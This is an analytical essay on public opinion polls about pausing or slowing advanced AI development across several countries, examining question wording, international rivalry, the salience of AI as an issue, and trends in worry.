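Waiting ten years is better than not waiting if x is below 10/8.15, or about 1.23, and waiting fifty years is better than not waiting if x is below 40/38, or about 1.05.

| Expected improvement in each year of life | Ten-year delay | Fifty-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Accept | Accept |
| 10% | Accept | Refuse |
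| 30% | Refuse | Refuse |

These results depend heavily on the risk figures. If the risk were 0.5% and delaying cut it to 0.05%, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile only to someone who expected an improvement of less than 2%. The same limit applies if the risk is 5% but a catastrophe would kill only one person in ten.

Few respondents calculate this way, and many care about their children and later generations, who would lose far more from extinction than from a delay in advanced AI. Still, if most people weighed their own gains this way, support should drop sharply as the delay grows from ten years to fifty, unless they expected very little from advanced AI.

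### When the benefits are named

In Noetel's account of the delay question, the risk appears as two percentages and the cost only as a number of years. Respondents would have had to think, without prompting, of patients who might die waiting for a treatment or of higher incomes arriving a decade late.

Another SARA question did name benefits, and half of respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Since 80% supported the ten-year delay, at least 30% of the sample supported it without ruling out the 1% risk. These positions are consistent, because 1% is a much smaller risk than 5%. But this group's support for a delay might weaken if opponents talked convincingly about cures.

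The half who refused seem to reject the trade almost regardless of what they are offered. A person with forty years left would have sixty if lifespans grew by twenty. On the selfish reckoning above, that person should accept any risk r up to the point where

(1 − r) × 60 = 40,

which is a risk of one in three. Including everyone else now alive changes the result little, since they would live longer too. People who refuse at 1% are presumably counting something else. They may be thinking of future generations, or believe that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives. Some probably don't believe that AI would deliver the benefits.

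Half the sample won't run a 1% risk even for such large benefits, which may explain why fifty-year delays remain so popular. People with that view are unlikely to mind much how long a delay lasts, and they are already nearly a majority. Another possible explanation is scope insensitivity, meaning that people approved of a proposal to reduce the risk of catastrophe and paid little attention to the numbers.

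A pollster could distinguish people who want the lowest possible risk from people who weren't reading closely by describing a delay that lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point but raises the risk of some other catastrophe by two. The first group would reject the delay, while the second might still accept it.

Many Australians may not see a delay as a cost. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports a survey by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which 65% said AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits. In 2024 the figure was 52%, so SARA's respondents in 2025 probably leaned the same way. In a Pew Research Center survey, 76% of Australians expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. A worker who expects advanced AI to replace them would gain up to ten years' wages from a ten-year delay.

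SARA also asked, without giving any risk figures, whether the government should prioritise managing risks or driving innovation, and 72% chose managing risks. That is close to the 69% who preferred strict rules to minimal ones in the Safe AI Campaign's survey. Stating the risk seems to have persuaded a few more people to favour caution, since at least 8% of the sample supported the ten-year delay but did not choose managing risks.

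Neither option in the delay question came near the level of safety that respondents said they expected, so support for the delay doesn't mean people would be content with the AI that followed it. In the same survey, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel calculates that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than that, so it would still be at least 400 times riskier after a tenfold cut.

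### When the rival is China

Public First asked people in Britain to choose between two national strategies. One was to "stay at the technological frontier" and develop AI rapidly, to make sure Britain had the most powerful systems in the world. The other was to develop AI responsibly, even if this meant slowing down and "letting other countries like China take the lead". The responsible strategy got 43% and the frontier strategy 39%, while 18% didn't know. With just over 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on that 4-point lead is about 4 points, so the two strategies were practically level. Dupont and colleagues found the same disagreement across demographic groups and political parties.

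Britons favoured caution by a much wider margin when the question named a delay but no rival. In YouGov's poll of late 2025, regulation that slows development led free development by 70 points, while the cautious side led by only 4 in Public First's poll, which named China. The mention of China can't account for all of that difference, because the polls were more than a year apart and having the world's most powerful AI appeals more than having a less regulated industry. But many people who would accept slower development for the sake of regulation apparently wouldn't accept it if it weakened Britain's position.

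In Public First's poll, however, the slower course was about as popular with China in the question (43%) as when the same respondents were asked about the pace of advanced AI with no rival mentioned (40%). Support for the faster course rose from 10% to 39%, so at least 29% of the sample wanted Britain at the frontier but did not want AI development to accelerate. Most of them were probably content with the present pace and had no middle option in the question about China. If so, naming China drew more support for the faster course from this middle group than from people who already wanted to slow down.

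Only 21% of respondents thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea, while 51% thought it was a bad one. At least 18% of the sample must therefore have wanted Britain to have the world's most powerful AI systems without thinking superintelligence was worth attempting. Many of them may not have connected the two, since 40% hadn't known that leading laboratories were trying to build superintelligence.

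Public First also asked people to explain their choice in their own words. Those who chose the frontier gave similar reasons, mostly about falling behind economically or becoming dependent on other countries. A 76-year-old woman wrote that China was "far too powerful as it is". Supporters of responsible development gave a wider range of reasons. Some feared hasty mistakes, others thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and one woman felt the country had more important things to worry about.

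Public First ran the poll with the Center for Data Innovation, which would probably have preferred clearly stronger support for staying at the frontier. The center's analyst Ayesha Bhatti wrote in the foreword of "widespread AI deployment and the opportunities that will come with it". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that promotes policies to accelerate innovation, announced the results in *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI*. Bhatti's conclusion that the public supports responsible development and staying at the frontier to a similar degree is a fair description of the result.

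The wording was less balanced because it listed two downsides for the responsible strategy, slower development and a Chinese lead, and none for the frontier strategy. SARA's delay question was slanted in the opposite direction, as the table shows.

| Question | Stated cost of waiting | Stated cost of going ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARA 2025, ten-year delay | Ten years | 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 0.5% | 80% would wait |
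| SARA 2025, named benefits | Climate change unsolved, no extra 20 years of life | 1% risk of catastrophe | Half refuse the risk |
| Public First 2024, pace | None | None | 40% slower, 35% same, 10% faster |
| Public First 2024, China | Slower development, China may lead | None | 43% responsible, 39% frontier |

Some British respondents might have answered the China question differently if they had read that racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, and some Australians might have reconsidered their answers after reading that China would ignore the delay.

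In Politico's poll of September 2026, about 53% of Britons said they would accept falling behind for the sake of safer AI, 10 points more than chose the responsible strategy in 2024. Some of the rise may reflect a real change of mind, but "falling behind" is also a vaguer cost than letting China lead.

### Waiting alone or waiting together

The Australian and British questions also differ in who would have to participate, and this difference matters more for policy. The ten-year delay in the Australian question could cut the worldwide risk to a tenth only if every leading developer took part, but Public First asked Britons about a slowdown that other countries need not join.

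Suppose that the risk falls in proportion to the share of the world's frontier development that a delay covers. A delay everywhere lowers it by 4.5 percentage points. A delay in a country with 2% of that development lowers it by

0.02 × 4.5 = 0.09 points,

and even this assumes that the work doesn't just move abroad. Acting alone might also cost less, since people could go on using foreign AI, but it would do little to protect them. The 80% in SARA is therefore not evidence that Australians want Australia to stop by itself.

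Someone can support a worldwide delay and still want their own country to race if others won't stop. Such a person thinks it best if everyone waits, worse if everyone races, and worst if only their own country waits. They would say yes to SARA's delay and choose the frontier option in Public First's poll. PauseAI's argument that no country will hold back for long on its own should appeal to them.

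In the British poll, 68% supported an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety, 25 points more than supported the strategy that might let China lead. Regular global conferences on AI's progress had 61% support, and tracking the data centres and advanced chips that could be used to develop powerful AI had 63%. A government would need such tracking to check whether others were keeping to a treaty. In ControlAI's poll a year earlier, 60% of British voters supported a treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI.

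The French results follow the same pattern. In CeSIA's poll, nearly eight in ten backed international bans on the most dangerous uses of AI, but in Politico's, only 42.6% would accept their country falling behind. In Australia, eight or nine in ten respondents to SARA's 2024 wave (the researchers' summaries differ) wanted their country to play a leading role in international efforts to govern AI.

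However, joint action is easy to support in these questions. Leading an international effort sounds prestigious, and respondents who wanted a monitoring body did not have to say what they would give up for it. Many also seem to want both cooperation and rivalry. In Britain, 65% wanted to ban exports of advanced AI to hostile governments, so at least a third of the sample supported both the ban and the international monitoring body. A treaty that slowed AI everywhere would need China's agreement, and some of these respondents probably consider China's government hostile.

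## Whether the finding holds beyond rich Western countries

A worldwide delay would need governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America to agree, but pollsters have asked about pausing or slowing AI mainly in seven rich countries: Britain, France, Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and the United States. Outside the West, China appears to be the only country where researchers have published answers to a pause question, and neither of the two Chinese surveys represents the general public.

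No poll from Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil or any African country that asks about pausing or slowing AI development appears to have reached an international audience. Local pollsters may well have run one that outsiders haven't noticed, especially in India, Brazil or Africa. AI Impacts' *Surveys of public opinion on AI* (2022), a list last updated in January 2024, has only one entry under Asia, although some of the global surveys it lists also cover Asian countries.

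### Two surveys in China

Within a week of the open letter of March 2023, researchers in Beijing surveyed 566 people across China online about its proposal. According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), 27% supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models for six months. In total, 33% supported some kind of pause, 31% opposed one, and 30% thought a pause wouldn't work. Most polls elsewhere don't offer that last option. Without it, those people would have had to take a side or call themselves undecided, so support could have been anywhere from 33% to 63%.

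The researchers don't explain how they found their respondents, who were not typical. Some worked on large models, 92% already knew about such models, and 85% had used products based on them.

A year later, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, put a similar question to 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. When asked about "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems for at least six months worldwide", 35% agreed and 43% disagreed. Net support was −8, compared with +35 when YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause without any context. Youth probably doesn't explain the gap, since among French adults in Politico's poll, the youngest were the most supportive of a pause. But students at elite universities have unusually good prospects in an economy built on AI, and they may differ from other young Chinese at least as much as from Americans.

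Both groups were very optimistic. In 2023, 86% expected large models to be good for society, and 80% of the students thought AI would do more good than harm. At least 19% of the 2023 respondents (33 + 86 − 100) and 15% of the students were optimistic but still supported a pause. In the 2023 survey, that is more than half of those who wanted a pause. Fear of extinction can't be the main motive among the students either. Only 17% of them saw AI as a possible threat to the human race, so at least half of the students who supported a pause didn't have that fear.

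Simperl describes a public that wants rules rather than a halt, which fits these respondents better than it fits the British. In 2023, 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services, including 83% of those who opposed the pause. Among the students, 85% said the Chinese government should regulate AI. However, Corvino and Li warn that people in an authoritarian state may give the answers they think the authorities want. The students answered anonymously but gave their WeChat IDs to get paid. Both regulation and rapid AI development are government policy in China, so the same caution could have raised support for rules and lowered support for a pause.

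### Countries without a pause poll

Elsewhere the evidence is indirect. In an April 2023 telephone poll by the news agency Kyodo, 69.4% of Japanese respondents called for stricter regulation of AI development (The Japan Times, 2023). The question concerned development rather than use, so it comes closer than most to a question about slowing AI, but stricter rules wouldn't necessarily slow development. In Deltapoll's nine-country survey six months later, support for expert safety tests was lowest in Japan.

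For the other countries, the best guide is how people feel about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries from the first half of 2025. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. These are the results for seven countries with no known pause poll.

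| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 9% |
| South Africa | 30% | 42% | 18% | 10% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

The "no answer" column is what remains after subtracting the other three from 100%.

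Concern about AI doesn't consistently rise with national income in these countries. Brazilians were about as worried as Americans (48% and 50%), while South Koreans, who are far richer than Brazilians, were the least worried. Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries found concern especially widespread in high-income ones (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*), but Brazil again ranked near the top, with 52% mainly concerned.

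In India and Kenya, fewer than half of adults had heard even a little about AI in 2025, so many people polled there about pausing frontier AI would make up an answer on the spot. Pew's Moira Fagan points out in The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) that people in richer countries have heard more about AI, and that greater awareness goes with a stronger belief that it will destroy jobs. This doesn't seem to fit Chilson's theory of technology panics, which might suggest that unfamiliarity makes whole countries fearful. The pattern within countries looks closer to Chilson's theory, since young adults have heard more about AI than older ones and are also more enthusiastic.

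### Why Gallup found optimism and Pew found concern

In September 2026, Gallup published results that seem to contradict Pew's. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, "more excited than concerned" was not the most common answer in any country.

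Both can be true even of the same people. In Pew's data for South Korea, more people were excited than concerned (22% to 16%), but by far the largest group felt both equally. The same was true in Israel. But in the other 23 countries, more people were concerned than excited. The two surveys therefore differ in substance, and Gallup's wording explains a good part of the difference.

In interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, Gallup tested a question asking whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried. Many objected to having to choose, according to Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. One Indian participant called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore asks a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling, so people can report both.

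Take a country with Pew's median answers: 34% more concerned, 42% equally both and 16% more excited. In reply to Gallup's questions, the 42% would presumably report positive and negative feelings alike, which cancel out. For positive feelings to lead, some of the concerned must report one as well. If x is their share of the population, and nobody in the excited group reports a negative feeling, the condition is

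16 + 42 + x > 34 + 42,

so x must exceed 18 points. Just over half of the mainly concerned would have to feel something good about AI too. That is quite plausible, since a person can worry about jobs and be glad of help with a letter. The Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026) describes a survey of 32 countries in which excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, and increasingly the same people felt both.

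Gallup also doesn't ask people who have never heard of AI about their attitudes toward it. People with less education are less likely to know about AI and generally more concerned than excited, so leaving out the unaware probably makes the results for poorer countries more positive. Gallup also describes AI to respondents as something that does things for them, such as writing text or answering questions, while Pew asks about its growing presence in daily life, which some people may see as an intrusion. Gallup's partner in the project, Microsoft, sells AI products, though there are good practical reasons for these survey design choices.

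The choice of countries also matters, since at least 12 of Gallup's 37 weren't in Pew's 2025 survey and optimism may be more common there. When Pew widened its survey in 2026, more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh, according to APN's Russian summary, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). In Bangladesh, though, only 10% were mainly excited and even fewer were mainly concerned, so more than 80% either felt both equally or gave no answer. Gallup agrees with Pew that the West is more anxious, since *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also notes high levels of worry in Western countries.

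Neither company asked about the pace of AI development. People who are optimistic about AI can still want a pause, as many optimistic Chinese respondents did, so Gallup's results don't show that the public in 34 countries would reject one. But they do make it risky to assume that the support for a pause found in Britain or Germany extends to Ghana.

### Regulation and innovation in six countries

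Demand for rules on AI seems to hold more consistently across countries than worry about it does. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports an April 2025 online survey by the research company Glocalities of 6,961 people aged 18 to 70 in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Respondents rejected the idea that technology companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions. They wanted the government to decide when AI is safe, but to regulate only high-risk systems.

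The rejection of unrestricted development is the most convincing of these results. AlgoSoc asked people how far they agreed with six statements, and the tendency to agree with survey statements would have pushed them towards accepting unrestricted development.

In Brazil, Japan, South Africa and the United States, economic well-being came second to human rights among the things people wanted regulation to protect, while the Danes and the Dutch put national security ahead of economic well-being. Technological innovation was a fairly popular choice in Japan, South Africa and the United States, so some people who want AI regulated also want the rules to protect innovation. AlgoSoc concludes that citizens are increasingly frustrated at being spectators of an AI race, but a single survey can't show that frustration has grown. Many respondents were also ambivalent about how to regulate AI, and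 AlgoSoc reports no question about a pause.

People's answers change with the stakes in the question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes results from the Ipsos survey for Google, which asked people to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI and protecting industries through regulation. Between 46% and 71% chose advancement, depending on the country. Someone who wouldn't slow medical research to protect an industry could easily agree with AlgoSoc's respondents about government control.

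### Whether English-speaking countries differ

Attitudes to AI also vary within the West. In August 2025 YouGov surveyed nine Western countries and found that people in the four English-speaking ones (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) were consistently more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In the English-speaking countries, between 31% and 36% thought AI's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, compared with 14% to 27% in the others. The countries differed most on jobs. Britain had a net score of −56 on AI's effect on job security so far, while Italy and Spain had slightly positive scores.

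The division is less clear in Pew's data. Italians were as likely as Americans to be mainly concerned (50% in both), and Britons were no more likely than Spaniards (39%). Pew telephoned people in Italy, while YouGov uses its own online panel, so some of the difference between the surveys may come from Italians who spend little time online.

Support for a pause doesn't seem to divide English-speaking countries from continental ones. In Politico's poll, the United States and France were almost level. Wherever the other four countries fell within the published range, the averages for the three English-speaking and three continental countries can't differ by more than about 4 points. A country's general mood about AI is evidently a poor guide to its views on a pause, even among countries as similar as these.

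The divide may matter more when waiting has a downside. In the same poll, Britons and Canadians were about 10 points more willing than the French to let their country fall behind in return for safer AI. Regulation that slows AI development was also more popular in Britain and Australia than in Germany, but support in Spain, the country most positive about AI in YouGov's survey, was only a few points lower than in Britain and Australia.

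### Limits of comparing countries

Differences between countries may come from how a survey reaches people. In poorer countries, online samples tend to overrepresent young, urban and educated people. Stanford HAI gives the example of Nigeria in a 47-country survey on AI at work, though the survey's researchers say the differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education. Adjustment can't supply the views of people who are never online. Poushter and colleagues found that people who use the internet almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, so online polls probably overstate enthusiasm where many people have little internet access.

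Google and Pew got very different results in India and Mexico. In Google's survey, conducted by Ipsos, 69% in each country were more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks. Pew, which interviewed people face to face, found 16% in India and 13% in Mexico. Pew offered a middle answer, but excluding everyone who chose it or gave no answer raises the excited share only to 46% in India and 27% in Mexico. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, including who took part. Pew found that fewer than half of Indians had heard of AI, whereas in all but one of the 21 countries Ipsos surveyed, over half of respondents had used it in the past year.

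Surveys in rich countries have a milder version of the same problem. For *2025 인공지능 인식조사* (2025), a survey of South Korean attitudes to AI, Hankook Research (한국리서치) invited 35,245 people and got 1,000 completed questionnaires. It matched them to the population by region, sex and age, but couldn't match them by how much they care about AI.

Translation can change what people think they are judging. Corvino and Li found no literal Chinese equivalent for "transformative AI", so they used the Chinese phrase for "frontier AI". Even with a good translation, people may understand the term differently. In Gallup's interviews, people mostly took AI to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". Someone who thinks of AI this way could interpret a proposal to pause AI development as a threat to take ChatGPT away.

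The habit of agreeing with survey statements also varies between countries. Suppose 40% of people in each of two countries really favour a pause, but 5% in one country and 20% in the other say yes to anything. If those people are otherwise typical, a yes-or-no question would show

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 43%

in the first country and

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 52%

in the second. A headline writer would report a majority in one and a minority in the other, although opinion is identical. Pollsters who take the pause question to new countries could largely avoid this by setting a pause against continued development, with a reason for each, as Public First did for Politico.

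## Whether the support lasts and how much it matters to people

Polls from different years are as hard to compare as polls from different countries. In October 2023, 57% of British voters supported slowing the increase in AI capabilities. In September 2026, between 45% and 51% of Britons chose a pause in Politico's poll. The difference, D, combines any change in opinion, T, with the effect of asking a different question, W:

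D = T + W.

Here D is between −12 and −6 points, so support fell by 6 to 12 points if the wording made no difference. But when Public First offered Britons the present pace as an option in 2024, support for slowing was 17 points lower than in ControlAI's poll. If its 2026 question had a similar effect, W is −17 and support rose by 5 to 11 points. The two figures are therefore consistent with either a clear fall or a clear rise.

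YouGov's two British polls for ControlAI look more comparable. In October 2023, 74% wanted policy to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities, and in January 2025, 73% favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence. Support for banning smarter-than-human AI was 60% both times. However, the first poll proposed the ban as an international treaty and the second as a law against development. Some people may prefer a treaty to a law that binds only British companies, so support for a ban could have risen over the 15 months without showing in these figures.

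Repeated questions are scarce across research on public opinion about AI. Our World in Data notes that most surveys on AI capture opinion at only one point in time. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* urges governments and research institutions to invest in standardised tracking.

### Growing worry

Pollsters have repeated some questions about worry about AI. The table draws on Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), the Lowy Institute's Australian surveys, and Ipsos (2026), which on 11 September previewed British results from its Global Trends survey.

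| View | Country and pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI creates more problems than it solves | Australia, Roy Morgan | 57% (2023) | 65% (2025) |
| AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years | Australia, Roy Morgan | 20% (2023) | 25% (2025) |
| AI's risks to society outweigh its benefits | Australia, Lowy Institute | 52% (2024) | 65% (2026) |
| AI is having a positive impact on the world | Britain, Ipsos | 42% (2025) | 35% (2026) |
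| Technological progress is destroying our lives | Britain, Ipsos | 55% (2025) | 62% (2026) |

All five changes are towards greater worry and are too large to be chance. Even if Roy Morgan surveyed only 1,000 people in 2023, the margin of error would be about 3.4 points on the 8-point rise and about 3 points on the 5-point rise.

Roy Morgan also guarded against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, by asking half its respondents whether AI creates more problems than it solves and the other half whether it solves more than it creates. The answers of people who agree with everything therefore largely cancel out. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement, which may have inflated the 62%. But if about the same share of people agree with anything every year, this doesn't affect the change over time.

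British confidence in AI has fallen steeply. In 2025, 42% of Britons thought AI was having a positive impact and 41% disagreed. A year later, those who disagreed led by 14 points. The fear that technology is destroying our lives is at its highest since Ipsos began asking in 1997, and is twice as common as in 2013. But that statement covers all technology, so smartphones and social media may have caused much of the long-term rise.

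Growing worry about AI doesn't necessarily mean growing support for slowing frontier development. When Roy Morgan asked Australians why they thought AI creates more problems than it solves, the most common reasons were lost thinking skills and creativity (20%), inaccurate answers (19%) and environmental harm (18%), followed by misinformation and job losses. A pause wouldn't fix today's inaccurate chatbots and might delay better ones.

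Minderoo's repeated question comes closer to measuring support for slowing AI development. Support for strict rules "even if it slows innovation" rose by 8 points in the five months to January 2026. Together, these results make it likely that support for slowing has grown in Australia, and probably in Britain too, but they don't show by how much.

In Britain, the growth seems to have come after 2023. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published in the week of that year's AI safety summit, reported that 35% were pessimistic about AI's impact, 35% neutral and 16% optimistic. Answers to every question had stayed about the same since May. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported an increase in worry, rather than in support for a slowdown.

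### The warnings of September 2026

YouGov published that article after a week of warnings about AI. That month, a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest, the company's chief executive called for a slower pace, and Ursula von der Leyen backed slowing AI development.

Several polls took place at about the same time. On 10 September, YouGov's *Daily Question* (2026) asked whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. From 11 to 14 September, YouGov polled Germans about a temporary halt, and Public First began its six-country poll on 13 September. Ipsos published its British figures the same week, but they came from a large international survey that was almost complete, so most of the interviews probably took place before the warnings.

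Even when a poll question doesn't mention technology leaders, respondents will have heard about them in the news. In YouGov's April 2023 experiment in the United States, mentioning the leaders and their fears raised support for a pause by 4 points. The news in September 2026 may have had a similar effect on people who were asked a neutral question, and perhaps a larger one, because a company's own chief executive was asking for slower development.

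If the news moved 4% of respondents from opposing a pause to supporting one, then without it Germans would have backed a temporary halt by 60% to 24% instead of 64% to 20%. The French would have preferred a pause to further development by about 44% to 37% instead of 48% to 33%. Supporters would still have led in both countries, but by less than half as much in France.

Evidence on whether the effect is temporary is mixed. In April 2023, Americans' support for a six-month pause fell by 8 points within days, though the samples also differed. But British attitudes didn't change between May 2023 and that year's summit, when warnings about human survival were again widespread in the media. Only 18% of Britons said they thought first of such risks when AI came up, while 50% thought first of effects on everyday life, such as jobs.

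Pollsters also ask about AI more often when it is in the news, so an average of published polls may overstate support in ordinary times. Suppose support is 42% in quiet weeks and 50% in alarming ones. If alarming weeks make up a tenth of the year but half the polls take place in them, the average over the year is

0.9 × 42 + 0.1 × 50 = 42.8%,

while the average of the polls is 46%.

Polls from the same week of alarming news can still be compared with each other. For example, the news can't explain the large gap between YouGov's and Public First's results in Germany. YouGov and Public First would have to repeat their questions word for word in a quieter month to find out whether September's warnings had a lasting effect.

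Some of the attitudes behind support for restrictions predate the September warnings. In 2023, 18% of Britons thought AI companies would develop the technology responsibly, and 14% were confident that governments could regulate it effectively. In October 2026, Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. The questions differed, so the results don't show that distrust has grown.

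### How much AI matters to voters

People can support a slowdown for years without caring much about it. Political scientists use the word salience for how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues. Ipsos measures salience in Britain every month by asking people to name the most important issue facing the country, and then any other important ones.

Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026) surveyed 995 adults on 5–11 August. Only 3% named AI or technology as an important issue, compared with 42% for immigration and 32% for the economy. Five respondents called it the most important issue. People could name as many issues as they liked and gave 2.8 on average, so the low figure for AI wasn't due to a limit on answers.

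Naming AI seems to be linked to occupation rather than income. Five percent of people in professional and managerial households named it, compared with none of the 117 respondents from skilled manual households. Only 2% of people with household incomes of £50,000 or more did so.

The September warnings don't seem to have made AI a leading concern. According to Ipsos' *Immigration still seen as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026), concern about inflation rose the most that month, by 6 points. This means at most about 9% named AI, though some interviews may have taken place before the warnings. Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026) doesn't include AI in its top five issues for November, the fifth of which was the National Health Service, on 17%.

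Some worry about AI may be recorded under other issues, since a person who expects to lose their job to AI might say "unemployment". The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that 54% of British adults are worried about employment, up 13 points from a year earlier. A third, including nearly half of those under 50, think AI could put their own job at risk. In Ipsos' August index, 11% named unemployment, so even if all of them had AI in mind, it would still rank far below immigration.

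All these measurements come from Britain. The issue may well matter more or less to people in Germany or Australia, who have different problems to worry about.

### Mild worry and regular use

The published totals for slowing or pausing AI combine strong supporters with people who lean slightly that way. Surveys about worry give some idea of the mix. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, with 29% very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned. If support for slowing is similarly divided, strong supporters are a minority of the public even when the total is a large majority.

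American evidence also suggests mild support. On the seven-point scale used by Bullock and colleagues, average agreement with regulation that slows AI was 4.90, less than one step above neutral. But an average like that can also come from a divided public, with some people at 7 and others at 2.

Worry hasn't stopped many Britons from using AI. DSIT, the British technology ministry, found in its 2025/26 survey that 56% of adults use AI that produces human-like text or speech. YouGov found in October 2026 that half of Britons use AI every week, despite concerns about privacy and trust. Over the previous year, use and worry both rose, which is some evidence against Chilson's theory that fear of AI will fade as people gain experience with it.

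Many people use AI with reservations. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% deliberately limit their use of it, largely because of privacy and security concerns. In mid-2026, Britain's official statistics office, ONS (2026), found that 41% of adults didn't think AI could have a positive impact on their lives, and 81% said AI made it hard to tell whether information was fake.

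Regular use of AI is some evidence that people don't see it as an emergency, but only weak evidence that they don't support slowing its development. One person giving up a chatbot has no noticeable effect on how fast companies develop the next model, so people can keep using one and still want development slowed, just as drivers can support limits on traffic. Use may matter more in a campaign, because half the country could be receptive to a claim, even a false one, that a pause would take away their AI tools.

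### Whether low salience makes the support cheap

These findings could mean that politicians can safely ignore the majorities in the polls. Respondents give up nothing by expressing support, and few people will choose a party for its policy on frontier AI. A government that imposed a pause would gain little from the many people who mildly approve, and might lose more from the smaller number who strongly object, such as investors and people whose jobs depend on AI.

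Let a be the chance that a supporter changes their vote because of a pause, and b the chance that an opponent does. With German opinion at 64% to 20%, a pause gains votes if

64a > 20b,

which means that a must be at least 31% of b. German supporters could therefore care only a third as much as opponents and still make a pause worthwhile for a government. In France, where people divided by 48.3% to 33.4%, supporters would have to care at least 69% as much. Low salience is thus a bigger problem where the lead is small. This simple calculation also leaves out lobbying and campaign money, which probably favour the companies.

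Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* disagrees with this reading. It draws on focus groups and the *UK Compass* survey to argue that the British public has already made up its mind about AI and that these views increasingly influence how people vote. That is hard to reconcile with the 3% in Ipsos' index eight months later. People in a survey or focus group about AI think about the subject before they say how much it matters to them, so they probably overstate its effect on their vote.

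Another reading is that the low salience is temporary. In Ipsos' polling, concern about inflation rose by 7 points between October and November 2026, and by 16 points among Labour supporters, from 28% to 44%. In official figures from ONS (2026), the share of British adults who selected employment as an important issue rose from 30% in mid-2024 to 51% in autumn 2026. ONS lets people select issues from a list, so its percentages are much higher than Ipsos', but both series show that priorities can change quickly.

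If AI seriously harmed many people, public concern about it could probably rise as fast. Prices and jobs affect people directly, whereas the September warnings concerned something that hadn't happened to them. Large-scale job losses seem more likely to trigger such a rise than another open letter, but voters might then demand compensation or a tax on automation rather than a halt to frontier training.

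Today's majorities might not last if people came to care more about the issue. Opponents would have more reason to make their case, and in Britain caution led by only 4 points when the question named China. Parties might also take sides. In the United States, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives (45% and 44%). A similar split in Europe would weaken the cross-party support that campaigners value.

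Attention can also fade before governments act. When ONS first offered industrial action as an answer, in the winter of 2022–23, 44% of British adults chose it. By autumn 2026 only 10% did, presumably because there were fewer strikes. If concern about AI rose and fell in the same way, an incident might push governments to start negotiating a treaty, but the pressure might fade before they ratified it.
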